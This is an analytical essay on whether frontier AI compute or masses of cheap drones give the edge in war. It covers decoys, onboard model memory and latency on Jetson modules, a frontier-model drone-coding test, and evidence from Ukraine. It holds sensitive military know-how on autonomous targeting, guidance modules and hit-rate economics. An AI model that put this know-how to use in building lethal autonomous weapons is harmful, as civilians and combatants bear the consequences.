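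Suppliers tend to be more confident. In *Agentic Warfare*, Scale AI, which sells the kind of system it recommends, promises that teams of people and AI agents will bring an advantage that larger drone swarms alone cannot. It urges the United States to move before its adversaries do.

### Faster research and better drone software

Frontier models could also improve weapons before a war starts. Hendrycks and colleagues say superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly every intellectual task, could accelerate all future military innovation. Their examples include a cyberweapon that destroys a country's critical infrastructure, a defence that stops ballistic missiles, and sensors that make the ocean "transparent" and expose nuclear submarines.

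Pruet and colleagues consider what would happen to submarines if, by 2030, AI made research on undersea sensors ten times faster. By 2040, the field would have advanced as far as planners would otherwise expect in a century. The last of the US Navy's twelve new *Columbia*-class submarines would not yet have begun its first deployment, and detection technology would already be 50 years beyond what the Navy expected at the end of that submarine's life.

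A tenfold speed-up is very demanding. If AI shortens a fraction p of a project by a factor of s, the project as a whole speeds up by this factor:

1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)

Suppose design, analysis and coding take up 60 percent of a weapons programme, and building and testing take the rest. Even if AI makes the first part instantaneous, the programme runs only 2.5 times faster. For a tenfold speedup, AI has to shorten at least 90 percent of the work, including trials at sea and the construction of factories. Simulations might replace many of the trials, and robots could speed up construction, but the claim then also depends on progress in simulation and robotics, which better reasoning alone won't deliver.

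Pruet and colleagues thought the case for AI greatly accelerating science was growing stronger, but they found very few measurements. In their example, AI had shown promise in the search for superconductors that could make submarine detectors practical, but had not produced a confirmed breakthrough. They also quote the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who warn that AI could slow science if it makes better predictions from wrong theories, because researchers might then keep those theories longer.

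Using frontier AI to write software for cheap drones is a much less speculative possibility. According to Amodei, AI models already write most of the code at major AI companies. A developer could use a frontier cluster to write, test and repeatedly improve a program for navigation or swarm coordination, then copy it to every drone that has the hardware to run it. Unlike an edge module, the copy adds almost nothing to the price of each drone. A country could therefore use frontier compute to give its commodity hardware an advantage, and both sides of the debate would be partly right.

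Frontier training compute gives an advantage here only if the best model can write drone software that a slightly weaker model cannot, or can finish it much sooner. A Chinese or Ukrainian team with a model a few months behind may write software that is just as good, because the program only has to fit the task. Each side also examines the other's wrecked drones, so the enemy could obtain a clever program if its developers fail to protect it. The lead would then depend on frequent updates, and a force that takes months to approve new software would lose most of that lead.

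### What computing power cannot find

Much of the case for frontier compute assumes that better analysis will find the enemy. The RAND report on four competitions, which also argues for large numbers of robotic aircraft, disputes this. According to ScienceBlog, the report argues that even a superintelligence cannot analyse information it does not have, so cheap decoys would keep working.

Suppose an army hides 10 missile launchers among 90 decoys that look identical to every sensor the enemy has. Each object has a 10 percent chance of being a real launcher, and analysing the sensor data on a larger computer can't change that. To be sure of hitting every launcher, the enemy has to attack all 100 objects, 90 of which are decoys.

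Suppose the enemy adds a thermal camera that flags 9 of the 10 launchers and 27 of the 90 decoys. One in four flagged objects is a real launcher, a considerable improvement. But the improvement came from a new sensor, and the defender can respond by putting a heater in each decoy.

RAND's other point is that extra processing power may not combine sensor data in time, because the number of possible matches grows so quickly. Software has to decide which detections from different sensors belong to the same object. With ten objects and two sensors, there are about 3.6 million ways to pair the detections. A third sensor raises the number of combinations to about 13 trillion, and with three sensors, doubling the number of objects to 20 raises it to roughly 6 × 10³⁶. ScienceBlog reports that RAND classes the problem as NP-hard, meaning no known method stays fast in every case as the problem grows.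 A defender can therefore respond to an attacker's extra processors by buying more decoys, which may well cost less.

This second point is weaker than the first. NP-hardness describes the worst cases, and tracking software often finds a good answer without checking every combination. Separate RAND research found that combining different types of sensor reduces the risk from adversarial attacks, patterns designed to make a recognition model miss an object, but that simpler ways of hiding are often cheaper and more effective than these patterns.

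Edward Geist, one of the report's seven authors, had already argued for deception in a War on the Rocks article (Geist and Blumenthal 2019). *Military Deception* contends that technologies of misdirection seem to be defeating the American ambition to see everything on the battlefield. It describes arranging decoys, false signals and real equipment so that neither people nor machines can make sense of what they observe. An army could also add flaws to its genuine radio traffic to make it look fake, so that the enemy never gets a clean set of real examples to learn from.

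Those who favour frontier compute have two good replies. First, the example assumes that decoys are identical to real launchers, which is rarely true in practice. Supply trucks visit real launchers, and crews follow routines. Pruet and colleagues ask whether AI will be able to infer secrets from information that nobody thought to protect. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official, told them that patterns in American operations could help enemies find US forces. A stronger model might detect such patterns in data that a weaker one had already searched. RAND's argument would therefore apply only where the deception is nearly complete, which is difficult and expensive to achieve.

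Second, the defender can use frontier models too. Hendrycks and colleagues' list of possible superweapons includes a "fog of war machine" that generates elaborate deceptions. According to Burdette, the RAND report itself recommends using AI for deception, as well as for mass, cyber resilience and mission command, in which subordinates decide how to reach a commander's goal. If planning a convincing deception takes a very capable model, compute still matters, but it helps the hider at least as much as the seeker.

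### Riding out the race

Even someone who expects AI to transform war might not want to stake a country's security on having the best model. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) make this case in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, published by RAND. They argue that the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, becomes a serious danger to the United States in itself if governments expect the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Frelinger and Mueller also worked on the report about the four competitions, so RAND's two objections come partly from the same people.

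They propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces as those forces change, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. The proposal draws on the Cold War, when the superpower rivalry became more stable partly because each side could absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate, so neither gained much by striking first. Similarly, if a state can withstand a rival's breakthrough in AI, the rival has less reason to use it for aggression.

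In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, another RAND paper, Jackson (2026) supports this with an economic argument. He expects AI accidents to be a normal part of life and finds that even a modest advantage in coping with them could grow into a decisive one.

Amodei's comparison suggests an objection to relying on resilience, since medieval swordsmen could not have withstood an attack by Marines. If the first state to build powerful AI can defeat every defence before anyone adapts, resilience only delays the outcome. The strategy works if the leader's advantage is smaller than that or arrives slowly enough for others to respond, and no one has the evidence to rule out either possibility. Finding counters to fast-changing AI weapons would probably also take strong models and plenty of chips, so a country relying on resilience would still have to stay fairly close to the frontier.

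## How capable a model can run on a drone

A drone whose radio link has failed can use only the model it carries. If a model small enough for cheap hardware can handle most of what happens in battle, frontier compute adds little at the point of attack. If it can't, the drone has to stay connected to a larger computer or leave the harder decisions to people. How capable the model must be depends largely on the task, because steering towards a target a pilot has already chosen takes far less computing than deciding what to attack.

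### From camera frame to steering correction

An onboard vision system repeats a short cycle many times a second. Each camera frame reaches the computer as a grid of numbers for the colour and brightness of each pixel. A small neural network turns the grid into a list of labelled boxes around objects, such as a truck. A tracker compares these boxes with those from earlier frames so that the software keeps following the same truck. If the truck's box drifts left in the picture, the software sends the flight controller a command to turn left.

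In terminal guidance, the pilot marks the target on the screen, and the software takes over if jamming, a hill or a building blocks the radio signal. The software does not need to identify what the target is. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes drones that store an image of the target and stay locked on to it as it moves, but cannot tell one kind of target from another without human help.

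A network for this job can be very small. A detector with 10 million parameters, at one byte each, takes up 10 megabytes, or about 1/800 of the memory on a Jetson Orin Nano. It processes each frame in a single pass. If it handles 30 frames a second, a drone flying at 30 metres a second moves only one metre between corrections. Ukrainian developers train small models on small datasets to suit cheap chips, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, and companies sell the guidance as an add-on module.

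Small models can choose targets too. Downing's *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* (2026) reports on a Swedish start-up's drone that does so without human input or outside communications. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has probably used such a drone in combat, the V2U, which lacks the parts an operator would need to control it. Such drones don't always choose well. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) describes one that picked its own target and killed three civilians at a petrol station.

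### Where small networks fail

Distance is the simplest problem, because a distant target fills few pixels. Suppose a camera sees a 90-degree arc and produces frames 640 pixels wide. At 500 metres the frame covers a width of one kilometre, so a vehicle seven metres long spans four or five pixels, compared with about 22 at 100 metres. This fits what a Ukrainian manufacturer said in May 2025 after almost two years of testing. According to the Institute for the Study of War, he reported that the cameras on first-person-view drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres and that the drones had trouble homing in on moving ones. A higher-resolution camera helps, but doubling the frame's width and height in pixels gives the network four times as many pixels to process.

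Clutter can make a tracker switch to the wrong object even after it has locked on to the right one. In combat footage from January 2024, a Russian Lancet-3 locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved just before impact and hit a pile of debris. The footage does not show why, but a tracker follows whatever best matches its stored image of the target. Smoke, shadow or a new viewing angle can make the wrong object the better match.

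A detector also struggles with things that were rare or absent in its training images. This is probably why Gupta and colleagues' warship detector did so much worse on a computer-generated scene. Rain, dust, snow and camouflage can have a similar effect. Decoys exploit a different weakness, since the network scores appearance and a good copy looks like the real thing. A burnt-out tank may also look enough like a working one to attract a second drone.

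*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) separates these problems of judgement from detection. Steckler is a former US Army aviation officer who now works at GovAI, an AI governance research institute. He thinks computer vision recognises familiar categories of equipment and people reasonably well, but that telling a soldier from a civilian, or a destroyed vehicle from a working one, takes more sophisticated models. He adds that the detectors usually fitted to drones now improve little on the leading tests, and that the best ones for edge devices perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions.

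More training data would help with weather and unfamiliar targets, but the most useful data is hard to get. *Computing on the Fly* (2026) points out that developers cannot safely cause sensor failures, enemy attacks or extreme weather just to record them. They can simulate these conditions, but a simulation may miss faults that appear in real flight. The remaining problems can take a long time to solve, as self-driving cars show. Steckler notes that Waymo's cars carry bulky sensors and large batteries, drive only on roads the company has checked, and still need remote staff to advise them in difficult situations.

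### Memory and speed

A vision-language model might do better at judgement. It takes in pictures and text together and produces text or commands, and its training covers far more than labelled vehicles. Such a model could, in principle, connect scorch marks and a missing turret with a tank that is no longer worth attacking. The difficulty is its size. The memory it needs is roughly:

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

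Developers can shrink a model by storing each parameter less precisely. This is called quantisation, and it usually reduces accuracy to some degree. At 4 bits (half a byte) per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 4 gigabytes. That fits on the 8-gigabyte Jetson Orin Nano and leaves half the memory for the operating system, camera images and the model's working data.

Speed is harder to achieve. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a short word or part of a longer one. For each token, the processor has to read the model's parameters from memory again. Electronic Design's *Mini SOM Brings LLMs to Robots and Drones* gives this traffic between memory and processor as the usual limit on output, which leads to a simple ceiling:

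maximum tokens per second ≈ memory bandwidth ÷ model size

Nvidia lists a memory bandwidth of 102 gigabytes a second for the Orin Nano. A model that has to read 4 gigabytes of weights for each token can therefore generate at most about 25 tokens a second. At that rate, a 50-token decision, about two sentences long, takes at least two seconds to write. A drone flying at 30 metres a second covers 60 metres in two seconds.

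Real speeds are lower. Nvidia reports that a 9-billion-parameter model produces 9 tokens a second on this module. If that model uses 4 bits per parameter, the formula gives a maximum of almost 23, so the module reached only about 40 percent of that. At 9 tokens a second, the same decision takes 5.6 seconds, during which the drone flies 167 metres.

Larger modules help less than one would expect from their memory. The table applies the formula to four Jetson modules, assuming 4-bit models and a drone flying at 30 metres a second. The bandwidth of the Orin Nano 2 comes from Electronic Design, and the other hardware figures come from Nvidia.

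| Module | Memory | Bandwidth | Distance flown during a 50-token decision: 8-billion-parameter model | Distance flown: model filling half the memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano | 8 GB | 102 GB/s | 59 m | 59 m |
| Jetson Orin Nano 2 | 8 GB | 120 GB/s | 50 m | 50 m |
| Jetson AGX Orin | 64 GB | 204.8 GB/s | 29 m | 234 m |
| Jetson AGX Thor | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 22 m | 352 m |

The Thor has 16 times as much memory as the Orin Nano but reads it only 2.7 times as fast. It can hold a much more capable model, but a drone using that model would fly much further before it got an answer. Some models reduce this delay by using only some of their parameters for each token, though they still need enough memory to hold all of their parameters.

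Electronic Design reports that the Orin Nano 2 can run models with as many as tens of billions of parameters, but a model with 30 billion takes up 15 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. That is almost twice the module's memory, so the model would need to be compressed much further.

The largest frontier models have more than a trillion parameters, according to the same article. At 4 bits each, a trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes. Fitting them in memory requires four H200 accelerators, which together draw up to 2,800 watts, not counting the rest of the server.

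### Weight and power

Suppose a small quadcopter uses 250 watts to stay in the air. A 25-watt module running at full power would shorten its flight by about 9 percent, and a 60-watt module by about 19 percent. The real loss would be greater, because a larger module and its cooling add weight. Four H200s would need 11 times as much power as the motors.

Small models use little energy. In *Cloud, Edge, or Split?*, Azimi, Farahani and colleagues (2026) ran a vision-language model with 256 million parameters on a Jetson, using pictures of bridges and power lines as input. Each answer took 26 joules, which the quadcopter in the example uses in a tenth of a second, so a model of this size has little effect on flight time.

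Delay was a bigger problem. Each answer took 2.76 seconds, even though the model was about 30 times smaller than the one in the worked example. The formula covers only the time spent generating tokens, and this model spent about half its time processing the picture first. It cuts each picture into tiles and adds a small version of the whole, so a square picture becomes 17 images. Each image adds 64 tokens to the language component's input. Using fewer tiles would make the model faster, but small objects would be harder to recognise.

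Engineers have nevertheless flown larger models. *VLA-AN* (2025) ran versions with 2, 3 and 7 billion parameters on an Orin NX with 16 gigabytes of memory. The test drones followed instructions with several steps, such as turning left, heading for a yellow cabinet and then finding a clock icon. The drones carried out one series of movements while the model computed the next, which hid part of the delay. This works well as long as the scene changes slowly, but if a truck turns while the model is computing, the drone will follow a plan based on the truck's earlier position.

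*OpenFlyV2* (2026) used a vision-language model with only 0.8 billion parameters to fly a quadcopter in ten real environments, including factories, parks and city streets, with all computing done onboard. The model matched or beat general-purpose models in 14 of 15 comparisons. This is good evidence that specialised training can make up for small size on a particular task. But finding landmarks in a park is much easier than finding a hidden enemy under fire, and the paper leaves faster and safety-critical flights to future research.

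### GovAI's assessment of current models

GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* (2026) examines whether general-purpose AI could let drones carry out missions without human control where the enemy disrupts communications. It compares the capabilities and speed of small and large models, and checks their requirements against what different drones can carry. It then extrapolates current trends in model efficiency to estimate when drones will be able to carry a stronger model.

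The study finds that general-purpose AI cannot yet match human drone operators in ability or speed. Small, narrow models respond quickly but cannot handle many complex battlefield decisions. Large models can weigh context, but nobody has shown that they do so reliably when conditions change, and they are too slow for many tasks in flight. GovAI still expects armed forces to use imperfect systems, especially for non-lethal tasks and in areas without civilians or friendly troops.

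Its conclusions agree with Steckler's, though his position at GovAI means the two are not fully independent. They are also consistent with the arithmetic. A model that takes two seconds to produce an output could choose a search area or recommend turning back, but it could not steer the drone over the last hundred metres. A designer could combine a small network that corrects the course 30 times a second with a larger model that updates the plan every few seconds. The larger model would then need to get only the plan right, and its delay would matter much less.

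### Onboard or remote computing

A drone can also send its pictures to a larger computer elsewhere. GovAI thinks the most sophisticated models will probably need this, but the drone then depends on a link that an enemy can jam or exploit. A model that runs on the drone avoids that risk but is less capable.

Azimi and colleagues measured this trade-off by running the same small model in three ways: entirely on the Jetson, entirely on a server, and split between them. In the split version, the Jetson processed the picture and the server wrote the answer. They replayed a recording of a civilian 4G connection to simulate the link. These are the average times from picture to answer:

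| Where the model ran | Poor link (2.1 megabits/s) | Good link (65 megabits/s) |
|---|---|---|
| On the Jetson | 2.77 s | 2.73 s |
| On the server | 3.87 s | 0.77 s |
| Split between them | 3.59 s | 2.17 s |

With a good link, the server was more than three times as fast as the Jetson, but with a poor link it was slower. Judging from these measurements, the two would be equally fast with a link speed of a little over 3 megabits a second. The split version was never the fastest, though it cut the Jetson's energy use by 42 percent.

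The experiment understates the benefit of remote computing because the server ran the same small model. The main reason to use a server is to run a much better one, and Azimi and colleagues did not measure the quality of the answers. The experiment also understates the danger of relying on the link, since nobody was trying to jam it and a good average speed is little help if the connection drops during an attack.

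Large numbers of drones make the problem worse. The average picture in the experiment was about 820 kilobytes, so a thousand drones sending one picture a second would need 6.6 gigabits a second of radio capacity. *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (2026), a research survey, also warns that communication and computing demands grow with the number of drones. Drones need less capacity if they query models off the drone less often. *CoDrone* (2025), for example, keeps vision-language models in the cloud and uses them sparingly.

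A fibre-optic cable avoids jamming altogether. Steckler describes a growing number of drones in Ukraine that are connected to their pilots this way. The same cable could in principle carry video to a powerful computer on the ground, so the drone could use a large model without carrying the hardware to run it. But the cable limits the drone's range and can snag. Since a pilot is already at the other end, the model would be worth adding only if it did better than the pilot.

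GovAI expects the most advanced autonomy to appear first on remote computers and on small numbers of large, expensive aircraft, while cheap mass-produced drones get more limited abilities. The robotic fighters in RAND's example have room for powerful processors, so they are better candidates for advanced autonomy than the quadcopters used in Ukraine.

### One to three years

GovAI forecasts that most drones will be able to carry a model equal to today's best in one to three years at the earliest. The forecast concerns memory and assumes that the limits on drone hardware stay roughly the same and that developers keep getting the same ability from smaller models, as they have in recent years.

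Suppose today's best model takes up 500 gigabytes and an Orin Nano can spare 4. To fit, the model would have to become 125 times smaller without getting worse, which means halving in size about seven times. It would have to halve every five months to get there in three years, or every seven or eight weeks to get there in one. An AGX Orin that can spare 32 gigabytes needs only four halvings, or one every nine months over three years. The date when a drone could run a model this good therefore depends heavily on which module counts as typical, and the AGX Orin costs more than seven times as much as a $400 drone.

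Some evidence suggests that models are shrinking fast enough. Deepu Talla, who runs Nvidia's robotics business, told Electronic Design that today's small and medium models are as accurate as the largest models of a year ago. He was promoting a module that runs small models. The models he described have 5 to 30 billion parameters, and the largest of them would not fit on that module at 4 bits per parameter. But if his comparison is right for models near the lower end, the early part of GovAI's range is plausible.

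GovAI says that the forecast covers only what a drone could physically carry, and that useful performance also needs progress in speed and in flying tasks. Speed could be a serious obstacle because many frontier models owe part of their ability to long reasoning, writing hundreds or thousands of tokens before they answer. At 25 tokens a second, 1,000 tokens take 40 seconds, during which the drone would travel 1.2 kilometres. A model that matches today's frontier on a written test could still be useless for decisions that can't wait that long.

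The comparison with "today's frontier" also uses a fixed benchmark. By the time a drone can carry a model as good as the best of 2026, data centres will probably run better ones. Command posts with a working connection would be able to use those models, while the models on drones would be a year or more behind. How much the lag matters depends on the task. Once an onboard model can reliably tell a decoy from a launcher, a better model in a data centre adds little to that decision, but it may still plan a better campaign.

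For now, GovAI advises the US military to keep training large numbers of drone pilots while preparing for rapid gains and building tests that compare autonomous systems with human judgement in harsh conditions. It also warns that China and Russia have the Jetsons now preferred for onboard AI, and that the best models anyone can download and adapt come from China.

### Frontier models as drone programmers

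Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* tested how well frontier models can write software for an ordinary quadcopter to find a particular person in an office and follow them. Andon Labs ran the tests and divided the job into five parts: mapping the office from video, locating the drone on the map, flying between rooms, detecting the person and following them. As a baseline, its staff, who were AI experts but not full-time roboticists, wrote their own software with the help of AI coding tools.

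Of the 15 models Andon Labs tested, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best. In at least one of ten attempts, its software reached the baseline on every part except mapping, where the best result was about 47 percent of the baseline. On the real drone, it followed a person more closely than the baseline software did. However, the mapping errors also caused navigation errors, and the drone once flew into a wall that the model had mistaken for a doorway.

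The models were also less reliable than their best results suggest. On average, Fable 5 reached the baseline on only three of the five parts, and the models' typical performance trailed their best by about six months. The drones flew slowly in a single office with few people, so the tests provide little evidence about combat. They give some support to the argument that frontier compute can make cheap drones better, since earlier models did worse on the same tasks. Armed forces may struggle to use this ability, though. GovAI reports that the leading American companies' safeguards against misuse make it difficult for drone developers to use their models to write code for military autonomy.

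## What AI-guided drones have done in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine launch thousands of drones at each other every day, and pilots still fly most of them (Hunder, 2026, *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*). The war therefore provides much more evidence about cheap drones than about the AI aboard them. Larger numbers, better pilots, heavier explosives and fibre-optic cables could also explain much of what the drones have achieved.

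### Millions of drones, few of them with AI

Ukraine built about 2 million drones in 2024, more than 1.5 million of them first-person-view, according to CSIS, which cites the defence minister. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French research institute Ifri, cites President Zelenskyy's higher figure of over 2 million first-person-view drones alone. The two officials may have counted differently, and both had reason to impress Ukraine's enemies and donors. The four million a year that Horowitz and Schwartz reported was Ukraine's production capacity. Kostiuk and colleagues say the government can afford only about a third of what its defence industry could produce. They estimate that the two sides make millions of drones a year and think Russia can expand production faster.

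They also write that drones caused less than 10 percent of casualties in 2022 and more than 70 to 80 percent by 2025. The source is an interview with one Ukrainian officer, Captain Oleksandr Yabchanka, who commands a drone platoon. He knows the fighting at first hand, but his platoon sees only a small part of a 1,200-kilometre front, and an interview can't substitute for a casualty count. The interview is also cited for a narrower claim, that drones lead 70 to 80 percent of combat in selected sectors, so the casualty figure may describe the busiest sectors better than the whole front. It is also hard to say what caused a casualty when a drone finds the soldier and artillery hits him.

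Whatever the true share, AI explains little of it. Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5 percent of that year's production. Even if they had flown all 10,000 that year and 75 percent had hit their targets, compared with 15 percent of other first-person-view drones, the AI-enhanced drones would have scored less than 3 percent of the hits. Some units and manufacturers may have fitted guidance modules outside this order, but only a very large number of them would change the result.

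Removing soldiers from an attack doesn't require much AI either. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and first-person-view drones, and no infantry. CSIS describes this as the first fully unmanned operation, but people steered the robots by remote control. Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) later presented a ground robot's use of AI navigation in combat as a world first.

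Ukraine's position at the front had improved by then. An NPR presenter introducing *In the Ukraine war, new ground-based drones are playing a key role* (Kakissis, 2026) said that Ukraine had turned the tide by revolutionising its use of drones. A speaker in *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, gives drones some of the credit but more to better cooperation between drones, infantry and artillery. Neither explanation depends on AI, so although they fit the argument that large numbers of cheap weapons win battles, they leave open whether small AI models matter.

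### Hit rates with and without terminal guidance

The strongest evidence for AI on cheap hardware is the improvement in drone strike success rates. According to CSIS, autonomous navigation raises them from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent, so one or two drones can do what would otherwise take eight or nine.

The lower figure comes from front-line Ukrainian operators, who told CSIS that missions with small, cheap first-person-view drones usually succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time, though highly skilled pilots manage 30 to 50 percent. The claimed improvement is therefore roughly fivefold over an ordinary pilot but less than twofold over a very good one.

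The higher figure, 70 to 80 percent, has weaker support. CSIS interviewed dozens of officials and manufacturers, some of whom sell guidance modules, but it cites no trial or count of launches for that figure. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* gives a similar number, 80 percent, but as what new drones could achieve if successful. A fair test would compare drones with and without the module under similar jamming, with similar crews and targets. Without those controls, the module could look more effective than it is because better units got it first or crews saved it for easier targets.

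CSIS also does not make clear whether its figure covers all drones launched or only those that got close enough to lock on to a target. Terminal guidance starts only after a drone has come within sight of its target, and many drones never get that far. According to the Institute for the Study of War, the head of one Ukrainian drone manufacturer said in summer 2024 that it was hard to keep a connection after launch because Russia placed its jammers along the front line rather than beside the targets. If 60 percent of drones got close enough to lock on and 75 percent of those hit, the success rate for all launches would be 45 percent.

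Some of the benefit may not come from AI. The VGI-9, one of the most widely used guidance systems, has a cruise-control mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction while it crosses a jammed area. CSIS thinks this feature alone significantly improves the chances of success, and an ordinary autopilot could do the same.

A hit doesn't necessarily destroy the target. CSIS says the systems bring a drone within a "reasonable radius", so it will probably hit a tank but may miss the tank's weakest point. Guidance also doesn't change the explosive charge. Ukrainian forces have moved from drones with 7-inch propellers to larger ones with 9- or 10-inch propellers, partly to carry heavier loads. This change may explain some of the damage that people credit to better guidance.

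Reports from users and makers conflict. CSIS says recognition software identifies targets from an average of one kilometre away in combat. But according to the Institute for the Study of War, the manufacturer whose drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres said in May 2025 that the technology was still "raw" and gave mediocre results on the small drones used along the front. Terminal guidance normally worked on his longer-range fixed-wing drones. Different cameras and targets could explain some of the disagreement, but the disagreement is still a good reason not to apply the 70 to 80 percent figure to every drone.

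Even a much smaller improvement could be worth the money. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes a module with a camera and a small computer for $50 to $100. The table assumes a $400 drone and the $100 version of the module.

| Drone and pilot | Hit rate | Drones per hit | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pilot, no module | 15% | 6.7 | $2,667 |
| Highly skilled pilot, no module | 40% | 2.5 | $1,000 |
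| With module, at the claimed rate | 75% | 1.3 | $667 |
| With module, at a third of the claimed rate | 25% | 4 | $2,000 |

For an ordinary pilot, the $100 module pays for itself if it raises the hit rate from 15 percent to just under 19 percent. A $399 Jetson would have to raise it to 30 percent. A pilot who already hits 40 percent of the time would need to reach 50 percent with the $100 module. Cheap guidance is therefore worth its price, at least for ordinary crews, even if CSIS's figure is considerably exaggerated.

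These crews may benefit most from quicker training. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. If that is right, AI lets an army short of trained pilots use more of the drones it builds, which helps it win by numbers.

### A cable instead of a computer

Both armies found another way to beat jamming while they were still struggling with machine vision. Fibre-optic drones are connected to the pilot by a thin cable, so they send no radio signal for the enemy to jam or detect.

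According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russian developers probably turned to cable-guided drones to avoid waiting for machine vision to mature. These drones caused serious problems for Ukrainian forces from mid-2024, and they were simple enough to make in large numbers. Kostiuk and colleagues say that Ukraine had experimented with them since 2022 but had trouble increasing production. By June 2025, Ukraine was racing to catch up.

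The fibre-optic cable makes a drone heavier, slower and harder to control. Russian versions usually fly 10 to 25 kilometres, though some reports claim as many as 65. Each drone still needs a pilot. Software has a clear advantage on longer flights and when skilled pilots are scarce, but the cable does much the same job as AI over the last few kilometres to a target near the front. The success of fibre-optic drones supports the case for cheap hardware but weakens the claim that this hardware needs AI.

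### Three assessments of battlefield AI

Three research institutes judged the technology within a year of one another.

| | CSIS, March 2025 | Institute for the Study of War, June 2025 | Kostiuk and colleagues for Ifri, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI did | Recognised targets, steered the final approach, sorted intelligence | Kept drones locked on to targets that people had chosen | Sped up analysis and steered the final approach |
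| What was missing | Full autonomy, and swarms beyond small experiments | AI drones at scale on either side | Large autonomous swarms, and machines that decide whom to kill |
| Main evidence | Interviews with officials and manufacturers | Press reports, official statements and combat footage | Interviews, research trips and open sources |
| What comes next | Developers add one autonomous function at a time | Limited use against targets such as armour and aircraft | A race to coordinate many weapons with AI |

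The later studies draw on the first, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The Institute for the Study of War cites CSIS for the judgement that neither side was using AI drones at scale, and Kostiuk and colleagues cite CSIS on what Ukrainians mean by autonomy.

The institutes also use the word "AI" differently. The Institute for the Study of War does not count drones that only lock on to a target as fully AI-enabled, while CSIS treats the same guidance as a major use of AI. Part of the "revolution" that the Institute for the Study of War says had not arrived is therefore what CSIS had already described as partial autonomy. Kostiuk and colleagues add that simple computer vision currently works better than complex AI for the final approach, because it is faster and doesn't need expensive hardware. Some basic systems only follow contrast in the picture and need no training. Such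 simple guidance supports the case for commodity hardware, but it is a poor example of an AI advantage.

Kostiuk and colleagues draw lessons from eight groups of technologies, only one of which is AI. The others are unmanned vehicles, electronic warfare, space services, combat software, defence against drones, the cost of air defence and long-range strikes. They conclude that AI works best when it speeds up analysis and coordination, and that small teams of people and machines are more practical than autonomous swarms. Several of their other lessons are about cost and numbers, such as their advice to build air defences from many simple systems that armies can afford to keep using.

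The same study's chapter on drones makes a bolder forecast, that the next advantage will go to whichever side first applies AI on a mass scale. This is consistent with the lesson on AI, which concerns the present, but the forecast rests on only two interviews, one with Yabchanka and one with Pavlo Horyachev, who trains people to use aerial and ground drones.

AI drones could also have a large effect without being common. Ukraine says that drones used AI to find and strike Russian aircraft after losing their signal, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI to find*. Aircraft are so expensive that a few successful drones could matter more than thousands of ordinary strikes. Ukraine's statement does not show how many hits depended on AI, because a drone that kept its signal could have relied on its pilot.

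*Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (Newser, 2026) reports that by January 2026, both sides had drones that sometimes completed the last seconds of an attack on their own. In October, Zelenskyy warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as the following year (Kakissis, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, 2026). Three Russian weapons give some idea of how close that is.

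### The V2U, the Molniya and the S-71M

The first evidence of a Russian drone that chooses its own targets came in spring 2025. The Institute for the Study of War cites a Ukrainian electronic-warfare expert who saw a group of six drones with wings in different colours, which apparently helped them recognise one another. The institute does not name the model, but the description fits the V2U. Each drone reportedly carried a high-resolution camera, a Jetson module, a laser rangefinder and a drive with a capacity of more than 100 gigabytes.

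Ukrainian observers concluded from this equipment and the way the drones flew that the drones navigated by the terrain below and found, classified and selected targets without an operator's approval. Ukrainian military intelligence lists the V2U as an AI-enabled weapon, but TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* notes that independent confirmation is lacking. The parts show that the drone could process images on board, but not how often it chose the right target or how much better it did than a drone with a pilot.

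Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 of these drones a day, in groups of two to six. That is a serious combat trial, but a small share of the thousands of drones the two sides launch each day.

The evidence for the Molniya is more limited. In 2026, one of these Russian strike drones hit a Ukrainian facility, and investigators found a camera and a computer in the wreck but no visible control antenna. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, inferred that the drone may now navigate and target without a person. He had previously seen this arrangement only on the V2U, which he thinks Russia is using to train its neural network.

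The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was steering the Molniya by radio at the end of its flight, but much weaker evidence that the drone chose the target. The facility was stationary, so the Russians could have entered its location before launch and used the computer only to navigate. TechRadar also reports speculation that the computer was a Jetson Orin, but no independent laboratory has publicly identified the chip.

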